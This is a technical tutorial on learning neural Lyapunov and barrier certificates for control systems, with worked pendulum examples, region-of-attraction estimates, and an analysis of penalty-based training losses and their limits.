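# Neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates: training with penalties, searching for counterexamples, and building the conditions into the network

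## What a stability or safety certificate is

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system is stable or safe if the function satisfies certain inequalities. The two most common kinds are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a chosen target state, and barrier functions, which prove that it never enters a set of unsafe states. For a long time, engineers derived these functions by hand for each system. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to be certificates, often for systems whose controller is also a neural network. Even if such a controller does very well in every test, the tests don't guarantee how it will behave in untested states.

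Proving directly that a system never crashes requires reasoning about every path it could follow, for all future time. A certificate is useful because it replaces this condition on whole trajectories with a pointwise one, which applies to each state separately (*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, 2026).

### State, dynamics and closed loop

Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, which has to balance upright. Its state x is the list of numbers that fixes what happens next: the angle θ from the upright and the angular velocity ω. Its dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, use these equations (a prime marks a rate of change in time):

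θ′ = ω
ω′ = (g/L) sin θ − (b/mL²) ω + u/mL²

Here m is the mass, L the length, g the gravitational acceleration, b the friction coefficient and u the torque from the motor. Near the upright position, the gravity term grows with the tilt, so the pendulum falls without the motor.

A controller is a rule π that takes in the state and returns the input, u = π(x). Substituting it into the dynamics leaves an equation x′ = f(x) with no free input. This equation describes the closed loop, which is the system together with its controller. Stability and safety are properties of the closed loop. When the controller is a neural network, the network is part of f. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), which presents a certification tool of the same name, includes a pendulum whose controller has two hidden layers of six units. Even with such a tiny network, the closed loop is too complex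 to analyze by hand. Even a damped pendulum with no motor has in practice no formula for its angle over time (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*, notes for an MIT course), so a proof of stability or safety has to work without solving the equations.

The equations above use continuous time. Much of the work uses discrete time, because a digital controller updates its torque at fixed intervals and many learned models predict the next state directly. The system is then written x_next = f(x), where f now gives the next state rather than its rate of change.

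### The Lyapunov conditions

Choose coordinates so that the target is x = 0, and suppose the closed loop rests there. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, loosely an energy, such that:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V falls along every trajectory, at every state except the target.

A function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere is positive definite. The requirement that V fall is the decrease condition. Checking it takes no simulation, because the chain rule gives the rate of change of V from the state alone:

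dV/dt = ∇V(x) · x′ = ∇V(x) · f(x)

where ∇V, the gradient, is the vector of V's partial derivatives. In continuous time the decrease condition is therefore ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0. In discrete time it is V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0, with no derivative at all.

For a worked case, let the motor cancel gravity and friction and add a pull back towards the upright, so that the closed loop becomes θ′ = ω, ω′ = −θ − ω. Take V = θ² + θω + ω², which is positive definite. Then

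dV/dt = (2θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(−θ − ω) = −θ² − θω − ω² = −V.

The decrease condition holds everywhere, and V shrinks as exp(−t).

The conditions force convergence because V keeps falling and cannot level off above zero. A trajectory that starts at V = c stays in the set where V ≤ c, which we assume is bounded. If V levelled off at some value v > 0, the trajectory would stay in the set where v ≤ V ≤ c, which is closed and bounded and excludes the target. The continuous function ∇V · f has a maximum on this set, and that maximum is negative, say −ε. V would then fall by at least ε per unit of time and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and the trajectory approaches the target, the only state where V = 0. The discrete-time argument is the same, with a decrease of at least ε per step. Most learned certificates cover only a region; a claim about all states also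 requires V to grow without limit far from the target, so that the set where V ≤ c is bounded for every c.

Many papers require the stronger condition dV/dt ≤ −αV for some positive α. This implies V(t) ≤ V(0) exp(−αt), so it also gives a speed of convergence.

A candidate, meaning a function not yet shown to meet the conditions, can fail them even when the system is stable. For the same closed loop, θ² + ω² changes at the rate −2ω², which is zero whenever the pendulum is still, even if it is leaning. Tedrake describes the same problem with the mechanical energy of a damped hanging pendulum. By LaSalle's theorem, trajectories still converge to the largest set of states in which the system can remain with dV/dt = 0. That set excludes leaning states because a leaning pendulum does not remain still.

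### The barrier conditions

Now suppose that the pendulum must never lean more than 30 degrees. A barrier function h has a sign that separates allowed states from unsafe ones. Dawson and colleagues make h negative or zero on the allowed side, while other authors flip the sign. For some positive constant γ the conditions are:

- h(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- h(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- ∇h(x) · f(x) ≤ −γ h(x) at every state.

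In discrete time the last becomes h(f(x)) ≤ (1 − γ) h(x), with γ at most 1.

Along any trajectory the rate condition gives h(t) ≤ h(0) exp(−γt). A trajectory that starts in the set where h ≤ 0 therefore stays in it, which makes the set forward invariant. Every unsafe state has h > 0, so the trajectory never reaches one. Inside the set h may rise, but the rate at which it may rise falls to zero at the boundary. The condition does not require the system to settle anywhere.

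The angle alone would make a poor barrier function, because a pendulum swinging outwards fast at 29 degrees is about to break the limit. The function h = V − 0.2, with V from the worked case, also takes the velocity into account. It meets the rate condition with γ = 1, and no state with V ≤ 0.2 has an angle beyond 29.6 degrees. Every Lyapunov function yields barrier functions in this way.

The idea goes back to a 1942 paper in German by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024). *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) restates Nagumo's theorem for learned controllers: the set where h ≤ 0 is forward invariant exactly when ∇h · f ≤ 0 on its boundary. The gradient must be nonzero on the boundary. With h = x³ and x′ = 1, for example, the condition holds at x = 0,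 but the trajectory still leaves the set. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the researchers who later introduced barrier certificates seem to have rediscovered the theorem independently and took the word "barrier" from optimisation. The condition with γ is stricter than Nagumo's because it also constrains states away from the boundary, but it makes a system that starts outside the set converge towards it.

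### Control Lyapunov functions

So far the controller was fixed, but a control Lyapunov function requires only that, at every state except the target, some available input makes V decrease. For dynamics x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, this means the smallest value of ∇V · f + (∇V · g)u over all available inputs u is negative.

The same V also works for the original pendulum, with gravity and friction. Torque enters dV/dt multiplied by (θ + 2ω)/mL², so wherever θ + 2ω is not zero, enough torque in the right direction makes V fall. Where θ + 2ω is zero, torque has no effect on dV/dt, but dV/dt = −¾θ², which is already negative. V is therefore a control Lyapunov function for a pendulum of any mass and length, provided the motor's torque is unlimited. A real motor's torque is limited, so the condition can fail at states where gravity overpowers the motor.

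Such a function can be used to construct a controller. At each instant, a small quadratic program finds the smallest input that satisfies dV/dt ≤ −cV for a chosen c. The program can instead find the input satisfying this condition that is closest to another controller's output, which makes it a filter for a controller that is not yet trusted. Control barrier functions are used similarly to enforce safety.

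### Why certificates are hard to find

Finding V was easy above because the closed loop was linear. A stable linear system x′ = Ax always has a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx, and standard software finds P by solving PA + AᵀP = −Q for any positive definite Q. No such general method exists for nonlinear systems. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, trace the use of Lyapunov functions to Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation. In the mid-1900s, mathematicians proved converse theorems showing that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, but these theorems give little help in finding one. Ahmadi and Parrilo also proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard even for cubic polynomial dynamics, so no efficient algorithm handles every case unless P = NP.

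The main automated method before neural networks was sum-of-squares programming. The user writes V as a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that make both V and −∇V · f sums of squares of polynomials, which can never be negative. This search is convex, so solvers handle it reliably, and Tedrake has found it surprisingly effective in practice. But it requires the dynamics to be polynomial, or terms such as sines to be rewritten. The amount of computation grows steeply with the degree, and the search is no longer convex when the controller is also unknown, as Dawson and colleagues note.

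There is also a limit that no amount of computing removes. Ahmadi and Parrilo, with Miroslav Krstic, found a very simple stable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree over the whole plane:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂

The system's solutions have an explicit formula. A trajectory from (10, 10) passes x₁ = 8,000 before converging to the origin. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, used such excursions to give a short proof that V cannot be a polynomial. A trajectory that starts at (k, 2k) reaches (exp(2k − 2), 2) after time log k, and V must be lower there than at the start. But a polynomial's value at the start grows only like a power of k, while its value at the later point grows exponentially, so for large k it is not lower. The same argument rules out ratios of polynomials.

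A function that flattens out far from the origin does work: V = log(1 + x₁²) + x₂². If s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1, then dV/dt = −2(s − s·x₂ + x₂²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The requirement that the certificate be global also matters, because the quadratic x₁² + x₂² already decreases wherever x₂ < 1. Yarbrough and colleagues certified the conditions for this system on the square from −10 to 10 in each coordinate, except for a tiny neighbourhood of the origin. Their network had two hidden layers of eight units, and certification took about eight seconds. The trajectory from (10, 10) leaves that square, so the inequalities on the square are not enough to show what happens from every starting point inside it.

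In July 2026, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) extended the obstruction in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, which gives a stable cubic system in the plane, with integer coefficients, that has no real-analytic Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the target. (A real-analytic function equals its own power series near each point, as every polynomial does.) They checked the main result in the proof assistant Lean 4. A network of tanh units is also real-analytic, so it cannot meet the Lyapunov conditions for that system on any neighbourhood of the target. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear.

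### Why researchers turned to neural networks

Dawson and colleagues argue for networks because they are flexible. Older methods fix a family of functions in advance and fail if that family contains no certificate. Large enough networks and polynomials of high enough degree can both approximate any continuous function, but networks scale much better in practice. Training also needs no human labels, since a computer can calculate how badly a candidate violates the certificate conditions at any state.

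The survey dates the first proposal to 1994, when Prokhorov suggested a method that used the network as a model of computation and did not scale. In 2005 Serpen framed the search for a certificate as an optimisation over network weights but did not demonstrate a learned one. In 2008 Noroozi and colleagues learned Lyapunov functions for simple systems with two or three state variables. Little followed until 2018, when Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to find the largest region from which a simulated pendulum with a given controller returns to its target. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao became the first to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using an automated solver to search for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. They certified larger regions than they could with a fixed linear controller or with sum-of-squares methods. Others soon extended the approach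 to barrier functions, including one for a simulated swarm of more than 1,000 agents.

Networks have not displaced the older sum-of-squares method, though. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) gave several tools five minutes per system on 109 examples from the control literature. Three neural tools found acceptable Lyapunov functions for 44 to 63 of them, and the sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS did so for 68. The paper's own method, in which a language model proposes the terms of a formula and an optimiser fits the coefficients, succeeded on 92. The argument for flexibility holds up best on a set of 200 artificial systems with non-polynomial dynamics, where the sum-of-squares tools could not run at all. The neural tools solved only 19 to 49 of these.

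### Infinitely many states, finitely many samples

Each condition above must hold at every one of the infinitely many states in a region, but training checks a candidate at only finitely many. For the pendulum, Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 sampled states, as many as in a 100-by-100 grid. The same spacing with six state variables would require a trillion states. A candidate that satisfies the conditions at every sample could still violate one between samples, and a single violation invalidates the proof.

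Researchers have responded in three ways, often in combination. Penalty training penalizes each violation at the sampled states and relies on the conditions also holding between those states. Counterexample search looks for states where the trained candidate breaks a condition and adds them to the training set, sometimes using an algorithm that can also prove none remain. The third approach designs the network's architecture so that a condition holds for every setting of the weights. For example, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) computes V as xᵀP(x)x, where a network supplies a matrix P(x) whose structure is meant to keep V positive away from the target.

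## Writing down exactly what is to be certified

All three approaches start with choosing the property to prove, the system to prove it for, the region of states, and whether time runs continuously or in steps. Two proofs about the same pendulum can establish very different things depending on these choices.

### The property

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, build properties from three requirements: arriving in a set, avoiding a set and remaining in a set. Safety requires only avoidance, while convergence requires the system to arrive at the target and remain there. A "reach while avoid" property requires the system to enter a goal set in finite time without entering any unsafe state on the way.

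A reach-while-avoid certificate guarantees that a trajectory reaches the goal safely, but not that it stays safe afterward. The certificate is a function V that is at most zero at the starting states and positive on the edge of the safe set. Wherever V ≤ 0 outside the goal, V must fall at some minimum rate γ. As with a barrier function, the sign of V keeps the trajectory from crossing the edge, and since V cannot fall at that rate forever, the trajectory reaches the goal. But V need not fall inside the goal, so the trajectory may leave again and reach an unsafe state. For example, a drone with this certificate could reach its landing pad and then fly into a wall. To prevent this, Edwards and colleagues add a barrier function that keeps trajectories that start in the goal inside a larger safe set.

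A Lyapunov function on a region proves that the system converges from some set of states around the target, but by itself it doesn't show how large that set is. Proving convergence from a particular set of starting states takes an extra step, described below. Some claims also have a time limit. The certificates in *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) cover reaching and safety up to a fixed time T, so a system certified for ten seconds may still crash later.

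### The system

The most direct way to describe the system is with known equations, but the equations can also come from data. The system in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) is a fixed neural network, and in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) one network learns the dynamics before another learns the Lyapunov function. A proof about a fitted model carries over to the real system only if it accounts for the difference between them. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* works from trajectories instead, and its conditions on how V changes apply along each trajectory.

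The state may also need more variables than the physical system has. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) certifies a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle. A second network estimates the full state, and the controller acts on that estimate. The certificate therefore has four inputs: the angle, the angular velocity and the error in the estimate of each. The certified region limits both the pendulum's starting state and the error in the initial estimate. The model includes no sensor noise.

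Disturbances can change the property itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier, consider a discrete-time system that receives a push w at every step. They require

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) measures the push and never exceeds a limit v. If V is at most ρ now and v ≤ κρ, then V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ at the next step. The system stays in the set where V ≤ ρ, provided that each step also stays in the region where the inequality holds. It need not converge, since the pushes never stop.

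### From a box to a region of attraction

*Nonlinear Systems and Control* (Schuster, 2024), a set of university lectures, defines the region of attraction as the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. Researchers usually check the decrease condition on a box, because many verifiers accept only regions with explicit limits on each variable. But even if V falls at every state in the box except the target, some states in the box may lie outside the region of attraction.

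Take a pendulum whose controller pulls it back towards the upright, but whose pull gives out at larger tilts. With x₁ for the angle and x₂ for the angular velocity:

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.8x₁³ − x₂

Use the earlier function V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², on the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. With k = 0.8x₁², the chain rule gives

dV/dt = −(1 − k)x₁² − (1 − 2k)x₁x₂ − x₂².

This is negative at every state except the target as long as k is below √0.75, about 0.87. Since k is at most 0.8 on the box, the decrease condition holds throughout.

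A trajectory that starts at the corner (1, 1) leaves the box at once, because the angle is growing. It passes x₁ = 1.12 with most of its speed left. Beyond that point the cubic term outweighs the pull, so any trajectory that gets there while still moving outwards never returns. V fell while the trajectory was in the box, but that did not keep it in. V is 3 at this corner and much lower elsewhere on the edge, so a trajectory can reach the edge while V falls.

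The remedy is to find the lowest value of V on the edge. On the side x₁ = 1, V equals 1 + x₂ + x₂², which is smallest at x₂ = −½, where it is 0.75. By symmetry, the other three sides have the same minimum. A trajectory that starts in the box with V below 0.75 can never reach the edge, because V would have to rise first. For every c below 0.75, the sublevel set V ≤ c is therefore forward invariant, and the decrease condition holds at every state in it except the target, so the convergence argument from the first section applies. Together these sets fill the ellipse V < 0.75, whose area is 0.75π/√0.75, or about 2.72, which is about 68% of the box's area of 4.

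The ellipse is only an inner estimate of the region of attraction. The corner (−1, 1), where V = 1, lies outside it, yet the trajectory starting there enters the ellipse within 0.2 units of time and converges. A different V might give an estimate that also includes that corner.

With more variables, the certified share of the box can be tiny. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) studied a cart-pole (a pole balancing on a moving cart). They proved that the Lyapunov function decreases on a box from −1 to 1 in each of four variables, except in a small neighbourhood of the target. The box has volume 16, but the certified sublevel sets averaged 0.021, about 0.13% of it. For a drone model with six variables, the share was under 0.02%. Geometry explains only part of this, since the largest ball that fits in a box fills 31% of it in four dimensions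 and 8% in six. The size of the box on which the conditions hold is therefore a poor guide to how many starting states a certificate covers.

### When one step can jump over the edge

The argument above assumes continuous trajectories, which have to cross the edge of the box to leave it. In discrete time the state can jump from inside the box to a point well outside it. Suppose the box is the interval from −1 to 1, V is x² on it, and V drops again outside, to 0.1 at x = 1.5. A step from 0.8 to 1.5 lowers V from 0.64 to 0.1, so it satisfies the decrease condition, but the state has left the box without V reaching its edge value of 1.

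A quadratic V avoids this problem because it keeps rising along every straight line out from the target. Training a general neural network on the box does little to control its values outside the box, so the problem can occur.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) follows Wu and colleagues in replacing the edge with a ring. Let X be the box on which V decreases, and let a larger box contain every state that the system can reach from X in one step. The ring is the part of the larger box outside X, and c* is the minimum of V over the ring. For any positive c below c*, a state in X with V < c moves to a state in the larger box that also has V < c. This next state cannot lie in the ring, where V is at least c*, so it lies in X. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the set of states in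 X with V < c is forward invariant.

The ring may have to be wide. In their pendulum model, full torque changes the angular velocity by 8 radians per second in one step of 0.05 seconds. Their proposition also defines the certified set over all states, but the minimum over the ring does not rule out low values of V beyond the ring. The algorithm they use avoids this problem by keeping only states inside the box.

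Yang and colleagues object that earlier methods took the minimum over the edge alone, which need not give a forward invariant set in discrete time. They include Wu and colleagues in this criticism, but Wu and colleagues' theorem does use the ring. The formulation that Yang and colleagues propose has a different advantage, which is that the certified set can extend right up to the edge of the box, and V need not fall at states outside that set. At each state in the box, the verifier checks that either V ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least the fraction κ and the next state is still in the box. The certified set is the part of the box where V < ρ. For the system x_next = 0.9x in two dimensions with V = x₁² + x₂², the formulation certifies the whole box from −1 to 1, whereas the minimum over the edge gives only the disc inside it, 79% of the area.

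A similar extension works in continuous time. Li and colleagues allow the sublevel set to reach the edge of the box, as long as the system moves inwards or along the edge wherever the two meet.

### The gap around the target

Most methods leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check. V falls more and more slowly as the state approaches the target, and its rate of decrease shrinks to zero. For the linear closed loop in the first section, dV/dt = −V, so at a distance of 0.01 from the target V falls at a rate of only about 0.0001. A verifier typically computes an upper bound on dV/dt over each small piece of the region, and that bound is usually a little too high. Close to the target, this error can be larger than the rate of decrease, so the check fails even for a valid Lyapunov function. Some methods instead allow tiny violations of the condition, which weakens the claim in a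 similar way.

The check can miss a real fault inside the gap. Consider x′ = −x + 0.05 with V = x². Then dV/dt = −2x² + 0.1x, which is negative wherever |x| is above 0.05. If the check leaves out |x| < 0.1, it passes, yet the system settles at x = 0.05 instead of at the target, x = 0. Yang and colleagues prevent this kind of offset by subtracting the controller network's value at the target from its output, so that a system at the target stays there. The target could still be unstable, with the system circling it inside the gap.

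Wu and colleagues showed that a weaker guarantee holds when the decrease condition is dropped near the target. Suppose that outside a small cube of half-width ε around the target, V is positive and falls by at least ζ at every step. A trajectory that starts at x₀ in the certified set then enters the cube within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave again, because V need not decrease inside the cube. But if the dynamics, the controller and V all have limited slopes, and the controller's output at the target is nearly right, one step cannot carry the state far. For small enough ε, the trajectory then stays in a small sublevel set of V and keeps returning to the cube. A smaller ε guarantees that the trajectory ends up closer to the target, but makes the check harder.

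The set where a trajectory ends can be noticeably larger than the region left out of the check. Suppose the check in the pendulum example had left out the square of half-width 0.1. The smallest sublevel set that contains this square is V ≤ 0.03, an ellipse that reaches 0.2 in each variable, so the proof would guarantee the end point only to within 0.2 in each.

Wu and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and described the gap for the cart-pole as 0.01% of the box. The gap is not negligible, though, because it is a cube a tenth as wide as the box, and its volume of 0.0016 is about 8% of the average certified set's volume.

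In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, instead of a cube. Between c₁ and a larger level c₂ they require dV/dt ≤ −κV, so every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the small set within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time. It then stays there, because V decreases just outside. These conditions guarantee that trajectories arrive near the target, but not that they converge to it. Because c₁ is small in practice, Li and colleagues still treat the larger set as an estimate of the region of attraction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Their proposition assumes that the Lyapunov function decreases at every state except the target, but their verifier skips a neighbourhood of the target, so they have not established convergence. A separate argument about the linearised system can sometimes prove it.

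### The entries in a complete claim

A complete claim needs the following entries, filled in here for the pendulum example:

- The property, with any goal or unsafe sets and any time limit: convergence to (0, 0), with no time limit.
- The closed loop, including the controller, limits on its output, disturbances and the time step: the two equations for x₁′ and x₂′, in continuous time and without disturbances.
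- The states at which the conditions hold: the box from −1 to 1 in both variables.
- The starting states that the claim covers: those in the box with V < 0.75.
- The neighbourhood left out, and the set where trajectories end: nothing left out, since the algebra covers the whole box, so trajectories converge to the target itself.
- The kind of evidence, such as a proof, a probability or a set of tests: a proof about the equations.

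## Training with penalties, and what a loss of zero shows

Penalty training alone tests the conditions only at sampled states, but most other methods start from it. A program samples states, computes how badly the candidate breaks each condition at each state, and combines the violations into one number, the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

### The Lyapunov risk

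Many current losses adapt the "Lyapunov risk" that Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, defined for a continuous-time closed loop. For N sampled states it is

V(0)² + (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ))]

Each term penalizes the violation of one Lyapunov condition:

- V(0)² is positive unless V is zero at the target.
- max(0, −V(xᵢ)) is positive where V is negative, and equals the amount by which V falls short of zero.
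- max(0, ∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)) is positive where V rises along the trajectory, and equals the rate of the rise.

The hinge function max(0, ·) is zero for inputs at or below zero and rises linearly above that, so a state that meets a condition adds nothing to the loss.

Chang and Gao (2021) point out in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* that a Lyapunov function has zero loss on any set of sampled states. A positive loss therefore proves that the candidate is not a Lyapunov function. But zero loss does not prove that it is one, even if the samples cover every state, because the hinge terms are zero when equality holds, while the Lyapunov conditions require strict inequality. For example, V = 0 has zero loss. So does θ² + ω² for the linear pendulum loop in the first section, although its time derivative is zero whenever the pendulum is leaning with no velocity.

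Training can also lower this loss by scaling V down, which removes no violations. Dividing V by 100 divides both hinge penalties by 100.

Chang and colleagues applied this loss to four simulated systems and used a falsifier to search for remaining violations. A pendulum and a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, both with two state variables, used 500 samples each. Training took 430 iterations for the pendulum and 610 for the vehicle. A two-link balancing robot with four state variables and a hovering ducted fan with six used 1,000 samples each, and training took 4,000 iterations for the robot and 3,000 for the fan. In six dimensions, 1,000 samples alone would hardly support a claim about the whole region.

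The pendulum's Lyapunov function met the conditions on a disc of radius 6 around the target, except in a small ball at the center. The radii were 0.8 for the vehicle and 0.5 for the robot. Across the four systems, the regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller, which minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearized system. For the fan and the robot, however, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical trouble in the solver.

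### Margins

The usual remedy for flat or shrinking candidates is a margin, which requires each condition to hold by some positive amount. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, a 2026 paper on railway power supplies, adds a positive margin to stop V from becoming zero everywhere.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a margin that grows with the distance from the target. It rescales the state to a vector z with entries between −1 and 1, and penalizes any sample at which V < ε‖z‖² or dV/dt > −ε‖z‖². With the same kind of margin, θ² + ω² no longer passes, while the valid function θ² + θω + ω² passes for any ε up to ½.

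The margin should shrink to zero at the target because the decrease in any continuous V does too, so V cannot meet a constant decrease margin at samples very close to the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow a constant margin for decrease, but their margin for positivity grows with distance from the target, up to a cap, which discourages flat functions.

The size of the margin ε is a compromise. According to Hu and colleagues, a large value forces the controller to react very strongly and can make training diverge. A small value permits slow convergence and can leave a gap smaller than the later verifier's numerical tolerance. With a margin, a valid Lyapunov function can also have a positive loss, because it may satisfy the conditions by less than the margin.

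### Weights and smooth penalties

Most losses multiply each term by a weight, because the terms can differ greatly in size. For the pendulum in their survey, Dawson and colleagues weight the value at the target by 10 and each of two estimates of the rate of change by 1. A fourth term, weighted by 1,000, measures how far the quadratic program that computes the controller's torque has to relax the decrease condition to find a solution.

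Without suitable weights, one term of the loss can dominate the others. Hu and colleagues found that this happens when the allowed range of a state is small. Dividing by a small range to obtain z makes the rates of change large, so the decrease term produces much larger gradients than the positivity term, and training does little to enforce positivity. They correct this by giving the positivity term more weight. When the ranges are large, the positivity term dominates and the decrease term needs more weight.

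The effect is strongest when the variables have very different ranges. If a pendulum's angle stays within 0.1 and its velocity within 10, rescaling turns θ′ = ω into z₁′ = 100 z₂. But if a linear system's variables all have the same range, the scaling cancels out, so a small range alone does not always cause the problem.

Another drawback of the hinge is that a state that barely meets a condition produces no gradient, so training does not increase its safety margin. Yarbrough and colleagues replace the hinge with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, with β = 8. At a state where V is 0.1, the slope of the positivity penalty is still about 0.31, which pushes V further up. At V = 1 the slope is only 0.0003. This loss never reaches zero, so their training loop stops when a verifier finds no violation.

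### Choosing the states

Drawing states uniformly at random is simplest, but it leaves clusters and gaps. Yarbrough and colleagues use Sobol sampling, which spreads points more evenly, and draw a fresh set in each round of training.

Some conditions need samples from particular regions. To train a barrier function h, for example, the program labels sampled states as safe or unsafe and penalizes the wrong sign of h on each set. The survey's example is a satellite with six state variables that must stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from another satellite. Dawson and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 256 units on 100,000 samples. They gave the two sign terms a weight of 100 each and the rate-of-change term a weight of 1.

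The edge of the region should also have its own samples, because the lowest value of V there limits the certified region of attraction. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) samples the interior and the edge separately, and penalizes values of V on the edge that fall below a chosen level. Another term rewards sublevel sets that cover more of the region. Chang and colleagues pursue the same aim with a term that rewards larger values of V at the samples.

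When the dynamics are unknown, the samples have to come from trajectories. Chang and Gao estimate dV/dt as the change in V between two consecutive states divided by the time between them. This estimate needs no equations for the dynamics, but its error depends on the time step.

### Training the controller and starting from a linear one

The decrease term depends on the controller as well as on V, so its gradient can train both. In the pendulum example from the first section, the torque u enters dV/dt as (θ + 2ω)u/mL². Where V rises, gradient descent lowers the torque if θ + 2ω is positive and raises it if θ + 2ω is negative. Either change makes V rise more slowly or fall.

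Starting both networks from random weights often fails, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli report. A random controller may make the closed loop unstable, and then no Lyapunov function exists for the other network to find. Their training therefore has three phases:

1. The controller network learns to imitate an LQR controller.
2. The candidate V trains against that fixed controller.
3. Both networks train together.

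Other methods use part of this sequence. Chang and colleagues start the controller at the LQR solution and V at random weights. Hu and colleagues first train V to match a multiple of ‖z‖². For a car model with seven state variables, Dawson and colleagues train V to match the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearised system for the first 11 of 25 passes through the data, then train it on the certificate conditions alone. Sum-of-squares methods failed on this model for numerical reasons, even with polynomial approximations.

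### A violation between the samples

Consider a system with a single state variable on the interval from −1 to 1:

x′ = −x + 2 exp(−((x − 0.55)/0.01)²)

Without the exponential, x decays to the target at 0. The exponential adds a push of up to 2 away from the target, but only in a narrow band around 0.55. The push is below 10⁻¹⁰ at x = 0.5 and x = 0.6, and negligible at the target.

With V = x², the rate of change is

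dV/dt = −2x² + 4x exp(−((x − 0.55)/0.01)²)

On a grid with spacing 0.1, V is zero at the target and positive at the other 20 points, where dV/dt is negative, so the loss is zero. But between two of the grid points, dV/dt is positive from about x = 0.5385 to 0.5613. Every trajectory that starts above 0.5385, including the one from x = 1, stops at about 0.5613 instead of reaching the target. The violating interval is only 1.1% of the range, but it prevents convergence to the target from 23% of the starting states.

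Random sampling does not reliably find violations. The violating interval is 0.0227 wide in a range of length 2, so 100 uniform samples all miss it with probability (1 − 0.01136)¹⁰⁰, or about 32%. With 1,000 samples, the probability falls to about 1 in 90,000. But violations quickly become harder to find as the dimension grows. A violating region that spans 1.1% of the range in each of four variables fills less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the box, and a million samples would all miss it about 98% of the time.

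A margin would not help here either, because the grid points meet Hu and colleagues' conditions for every ε up to 1. A margin ensures that the conditions hold between samples only if there is also a limit on how fast dV/dt can change there. In this example, dV/dt rises from about −0.5 at x = 0.53 to 1.6 at x = 0.55.

A small loss is not close to a proof either. Averaging the penalty exactly over the whole interval would give a loss of only about 0.01.

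Simulating whole trajectories would be a better test in this case. Each trajectory from a random starting state has a 23% chance of ending at the wrong point, so 100 simulations would almost certainly expose the fault, provided the time step is below about 0.04. With longer steps, the simulated state could jump over the band.

### What a loss of zero supports

A loss of zero shows that the candidate met the penalized conditions at the sampled states, for the model used in training. The conditions may still fail between samples. Even if they hold throughout a box, establishing a region of attraction requires the extra step described in the previous section.

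A loss of zero can mean little. In *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Shen (2025) fits a quadratic V to recorded tracking errors, with a hinge penalty on dV/dt plus a margin. In some runs the loss was zero before training began, because the random initial weights already met the condition at every data point. Shen attributes this to stable systems having many Lyapunov functions, but a small data set that is easy to satisfy would have the same effect.

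Shen then applied the method to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. To allow for noise, Shen required only that dV/dt ≤ ε, where ε is the smallest non-negative constant that works for all samples. For a normal part of the flight, ε was 4.89, and Shen concluded that the aircraft was stable. But such a constant exists for any finite data set, and a positive constant allows V to grow forever, so the inequality does not establish stability. On data from the incident itself, training diverged. Shen rightly notes that a failed search does not prove instability.

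A loss of zero can prove that a certificate is valid when the problem has special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains barrier networks that are monotone in the state and shows that a loss of zero is then equivalent to meeting the barrier conditions. Monotonicity helps because an increasing function, unlike a general network, always takes its largest value over a box at one known corner, so a single evaluation can bound it over the whole box.

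### Robots tested on samples alone

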